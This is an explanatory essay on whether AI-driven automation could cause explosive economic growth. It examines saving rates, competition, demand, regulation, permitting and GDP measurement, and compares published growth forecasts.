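| | ρ = 1% a year | ρ = 10% | ρ = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 1 | 1.2 years | 1.4 years | 2.4 years |
| η = 1.5 | 1.8 years | 2.1 years | 3.6 years |
| η = 2 | 2.4 years | 2.8 years | 4.8 years |

Most estimates of η lie between 1 and 2. In a survey of more than 200 economists, the most common answer was 1 and the average was 1.35. A ρ of 30 per cent would make sense for people who believed they had a one-in-four chance each year of losing everything. Binder notes that ρ could be large enough to matter if rapid growth brought political instability or a high risk of catastrophe, but gives no such figure.

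Within this model, low saving alone cannot bring growth down to today's rates. With η at 1.5, growth of 3 per cent would require a ρ of about 55 per cent, meaning that people valued their welfare a year from now little more than half as much as their welfare today. But all the evidence on η comes from economies where saving earns a few per cent, and Binder sees no good reason to trust any particular model of saving during such rapid change. Attractive new consumer goods would reduce saving, and a military rivalry would increase it.

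*The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that if people consumed a constant 80 per cent of GDP and saved the rest, electricity and other utilities would still double in under six years, assuming plants ran around the clock and construction had no lags. Some East Asian countries have saved around 40 per cent of GDP. The owners of machines might save even more, since they would be richer than most people are now.

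### Would competition force people to save?

Binder argues that anyone who consumed a lot would soon fall behind. Suppose two countries start at the same size and could each grow at 0.80 a year. One reinvests everything and the other reinvests half. After two years the first produces 2.2 times as much as the second.

However, the first country has built no weapons in that time. The second has had half its output free, a total of about one and a half times its original yearly output. If it spent all of this on arms, it could attack while its rival had none. But the first country could match that arsenal in less than four months if its factories could switch to weapons. The argument is therefore strong for countries that fear each other and have some protection at the start. If both reinvest everything, neither gains an advantage and both give up consumption, so they would have a reason to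 agree on a slower pace.

Competition between private owners works more slowly, so natural limits could arrive before the thriftiest owners dominated. Suppose a tenth of all machines belong to people who reinvest everything, and their stock grows at a rate of 0.59 a year while everyone else's grows at 0.32. The thrifty owners would have half of all machines after about eight years. By then the economy would be 24 times its original size, close to the point at which solar panels on a tenth of the land could no longer power it. If the thrifty owners started with 1 per cent, they would need 17 years, and before then the economy would need more power than panels on all land could supply.

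### Who would buy the output?

A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would be "buying a car every other day". Firms produce things because somebody eventually wants them, so if people remain in control, the economy should grow no faster than their wants. Another reader doubted that people could afford the output, expecting wages to fall while the boom drove up the prices of energy and raw materials, and high interest rates to hurt anyone with debts to refinance.

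The second objection is right about the hardship but does not show that total demand would be too low. Selling output creates income for someone. If wages fell from 60 to 5 per cent of income, the other 95 per cent would go to the owners of machines and land, who could spend it on consumer goods or more machines. Demand would fall short only if the owners held money without spending or lending it, which would be unattractive when investing in machines returned 50 per cent a year. Governments could also tax the owners and spend the revenue.

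The first objection is harder to answer, because machines are worth building only if someone wants what they will eventually make. In Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, the economist Philip Trammell imagines an economy that produces only horses. People there would rather have ten horses than five, but no number of horses would make them as well off as a middle-class American. In the Ramsey rule, η therefore rises as people get more of the same goods, so they save less and growth slows. New kinds of goods could keep η low.

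Existing wants would create enough demand for the first few doublings of output. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, which would take about seven years at a growth rate of 0.32. Cheap production would also create demand for things few people can afford now, such as custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care. Forethought says cheap physical labour could also relieve hunger and disease.

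Poor people can add to demand only if they have money, though. Without redistribution or widely shared ownership, production would depend on what governments and a smaller group of owners wanted. One reader replied that these owners and governments could always spend more on an arms race, or on remaking the world to suit an ideology or religion. The reader who had asked about cars answered that these were very specific scenarios rather than a normal extension of today's economy. Military demand could sustain growth after consumers had enough, but growth would then depend on political rivalry.

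### Regulation and slow adoption

*Explosive growth from AI automation* discusses three ways governments could hold back AI. They could restrict the largest training runs, ban AI from certain work, such as work in courts and hospitals, or interpret copyright so strictly that developers lack data. Training currently needs huge data centres, which are easy to find and inspect. A visible AI accident could also create public support for strict rules.

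Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. The economic and military gains would be so large that they expect regulation to work like nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. Restrictions on training would also get harder to enforce as the computing it requires falls. The estimates they cite show that the computing needed for a given performance in image recognition has halved every 9 to 16 months. At that pace, training a system to the same performance would take about a thousandth of the original computing after 7.5 to 13 years.

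They also point to England, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. People smuggled out machines, blueprints and workers anyway, and Parliament had given up the policy by the 1840s. This shows how hard it is to keep a useful technology from people who want it, but it is weaker evidence about whether a country can decide not to use one itself.

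A ban on AI in courts and hospitals would slow GDP growth more than industrial growth, because machines could still make machines. Rules about mines, building sites and factories would affect self-replication more, but Erdil and Besiroglu focus on AI systems.

Slow adoption could prevent explosive growth even without a ban. In one of their examples, machines cheaply automate 90 per cent of tasks and output rises a hundredfold. If that rise takes ten years, output grows by 58 per cent a year. If it takes 18 years, annual growth is about 30 per cent, their threshold for explosive growth, and if it takes 50 years, annual growth is less than 10 per cent. They concede that such long delays are possible.

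Binder expects slow adoption to delay an industrial explosion by a few years at most. An AI system that can do a job as a skilled employee would requires less reorganisation than earlier technologies did, and people took up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. That evidence is about software that runs on computers people already have, whereas robots also need factories, power and sites.

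### Building permits

Slow permitting need not reduce the long-run growth rate as much as slow construction does, because a pending application ties up mainly a site and some planning work rather than the steel and machinery in a half-built factory. If permits took two years and the economy grew at 0.59 a year, builders would need to apply for a little over three times as much capacity as they were starting to build. If permits took four years, they would need to apply for about eleven times as much.

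Applying for permits in advance works only if the authorities can handle a growing number of applications. If they approved a fixed amount of new capacity each year, growth would become linear, as it does for a factory that depends on a fixed supply of imported parts. The first wave of factories would also have to wait the full two or four years, because nobody would have applied in advance.

Permits are part of the reason robot factories take much longer to build in most Western countries than in China. Data centres also involve long waits. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) cites company filings showing that the value of leases Microsoft had signed but not yet begun rose from $93 billion in June 2025 to $197 billion in March 2026. Some of these leases will not start until the company's 2031 financial year. The figures do not separate permit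 delays from construction time or planning ahead, so they are weak evidence about regulation.

### Is one permissive country enough?

Binder thinks that even strict rules in most places would not stop an industrial explosion. If one American state banned the robots, firms would build in a neighboring state. If the United States banned them, China might still allow them, and if both banned them, they would still have to prevent every other country from going ahead. Other countries would be under strong pressure to follow, because in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production.

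A small country could catch up with the rest of the world quickly. Suppose it has 1 per cent of world output and invests 13 per cent of its GDP in an automated sector that grows at 0.6 a year. The seed formula used earlier for the United States implies that this sector would match today's world economy in about 12 years. Energy need not prevent this, because if the country also had 1 per cent of the world's land, solar panels on about a third of its land would supply as much energy as the world now uses.

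Closure is a bigger obstacle, because the countries that make the chips, precision parts and machine tools a small country lacks could refuse to sell them. A permissive country would then have to build those industries itself, which could take much longer than 12 years. One permissive country is therefore enough only if it is large, has suppliers abroad or can wait. A ban would also be hard to maintain if the countries enforcing it were giving up large gains. The research organisation RAND simulated the United States economy and found that allowing AI agents, instead of limiting AI to tools, could add an average of 3.8 percentage points to yearly growth up to 2045. By then, the simulated economies with agents were nearly four times larger than those limited to tools, although a steady gap of 3.8 points would only about double output in 20 years. RAND assumed that developers had solved the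 safety problems, which are a main reason for restraint.

### Why GDP might rise more slowly than output

Physical output could double every year while GDP grew much more slowly. Trammell explains that growth in real consumption is an average of the growth in each good's quantity, weighted by its share of spending. Suppose the quantity of machine-made goods doubles every year, a continuous rate of 69 per cent, while services that need people grow by 2 per cent. If machine-made goods take a fifth of spending, real consumption grows by about 15 per cent a year. If cost disease has reduced their share to a twentieth, it grows by about 5 per cent.

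But GDP includes investment as well as consumption. In an economy that put half its spending into new machines, those machines alone would add about 35 percentage points to GDP growth. A large gap is therefore more likely after the investment boom, or if official price indexes don't fully capture how much cheaper machines have become. GDP can also overstate how much people benefit from growth. If the herd in Trammell's horse economy doubled every year, GDP would double too, even though people would soon have little use for more horses.

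AI is already a sector whose growth is hard to see. In *Where is AI in GDP statistics*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate that the American AI sector produced about $250 billion of output in 2025, and that its quality-adjusted output was growing by roughly 2,600 per cent a year. The newsletter Import AI gives the steps behind a slightly lower figure. Spending on AI computing rose from $90 billion in 2024 to $219 billion in 2025. Newer chips did more work per dollar, and better software got more out of each chip, so quality-adjusted output rose by 2,271 per cent, or about 24-fold. Spending rose only 2.4-fold, which implies that the price of a given amount of AI fell by about 90 per cent.

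The growth of AI computing is hard to see in GDP partly because the sector is small, but also because official prices do not record most of the improvement and firms buy much of this AI as an input, which GDP counts only through the goods and services they sell. The sector averaged about half a per cent of GDP over the two years. Even at that size, by Trammell's formula, a 24-fold rise in its output would add about 1.6 points to growth, which would be obvious in an economy that normally grows by 2 or 3 per cent.

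A reader of Import AI objected that GDP already includes everything people buy, and that it is meant to measure past activity rather than predict the future. The objection is fair about the money spent, but the dispute is over how much more people get for that money, and 24 times as much computing at a given quality is unlikely to be worth 24 times as much to them. For self-replicating machines, tonnes of steel, kilowatt-hours and numbers of robots would be clearer signs of growth than GDP.

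### Comparing the forecasts

Published forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ by a factor of hundreds. Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by about 0.7 per cent in total over ten years. He added up the savings from tasks that AI could do. Binder objects that this method essentially freezes AI's abilities at their 2023 level.

Wachter and Wachter start from investment by five large technology firms, which rose from $155 billion in 2022 to a forecast $755 billion in 2026 and could reach $1.09 trillion in 2027. If the firms expect at least to break even, they must believe that productivity in the AI sector will rise about 2.7-fold. The model then adds two years, each with a 50 per cent chance of another jump of the same size. The extra GDP growth by 2030 totals between 5 and 58 percentage points.

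This method has the advantage of using decisions that cost real money. But firms can be wrong, and each might invest mainly for fear of losing customers to the others. The model also assumes that wages and finance adjust without difficulty.

| Forecast | Result | Assumption about technology | Assumption about the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.7% higher productivity after ten years | AI stays close to its 2023 abilities | Gains come from savings on individual tasks |
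| RAND | 3.8 points more growth a year with AI agents than with tools | Agents are safe | Governments allow them |
| Wachter and Wachter | 5–58 points of extra GDP by 2030, then about 7% growth a year on average | One jump in AI productivity, possibly followed by more | Firms' investment reveals realistic expectations |
| *Explosive growth from AI automation* | About even odds of growth above 30% a year by 2100 | AI can replace people in most or all work | Regulation and scarce inputs may slow growth but don't clearly prevent it |
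| Binder | Physical output grows by 0.32 a year with consumption, 0.59 without | Machines do all work, using 2017 methods | Owners reinvest half or more, and governments permit it |

In the default scenario of GATE, a model from Epoch AI, world GDP grows by 23 per cent in 2027, according to Empiricrafting's *Techno Prophets Try Macroeconomics*. Nothing in the American figures for 2026 suggests that growth is about to rise that much.

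Acemoglu and Binder differ mostly in the technology they assume. Acemoglu estimates what AI of roughly the 2023 kind would add to economic output within a decade, while Binder asks what happens once machines can do everything, so both could be right. AI is already much more capable than it was in 2023, so Acemoglu's figure looks too low as a forecast. Whether and how soon machines can take over the last physical tasks also depends on technology.

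Other disagreements would remain even if machines could do nearly all work. In *The Great Inflection*, an older debate in Asterisk, Tamay Besiroglu gave a 65 per cent chance of explosive growth once AI automates the vast majority of tasks. The economist Matt Clancy gave 10 to 20 per cent once AI is in use throughout the economy. They could agree about what AI can do and still disagree about how easily people switch between goods, how much owners save and how quickly firms adopt new methods.

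Some critics object to the growth theory itself. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* traces the explosive forecasts largely to the AK model, in which more capital never brings diminishing returns. That is a strong assumption, but Erdil and Besiroglu's weaker condition for accelerating growth allows some diminishing returns if research keeps improving technology. Binder's calculation doesn't need better technology, but it does need land and energy to remain plentiful. The low elasticities found for pre-industrial England are a reason to doubt that they would for long.
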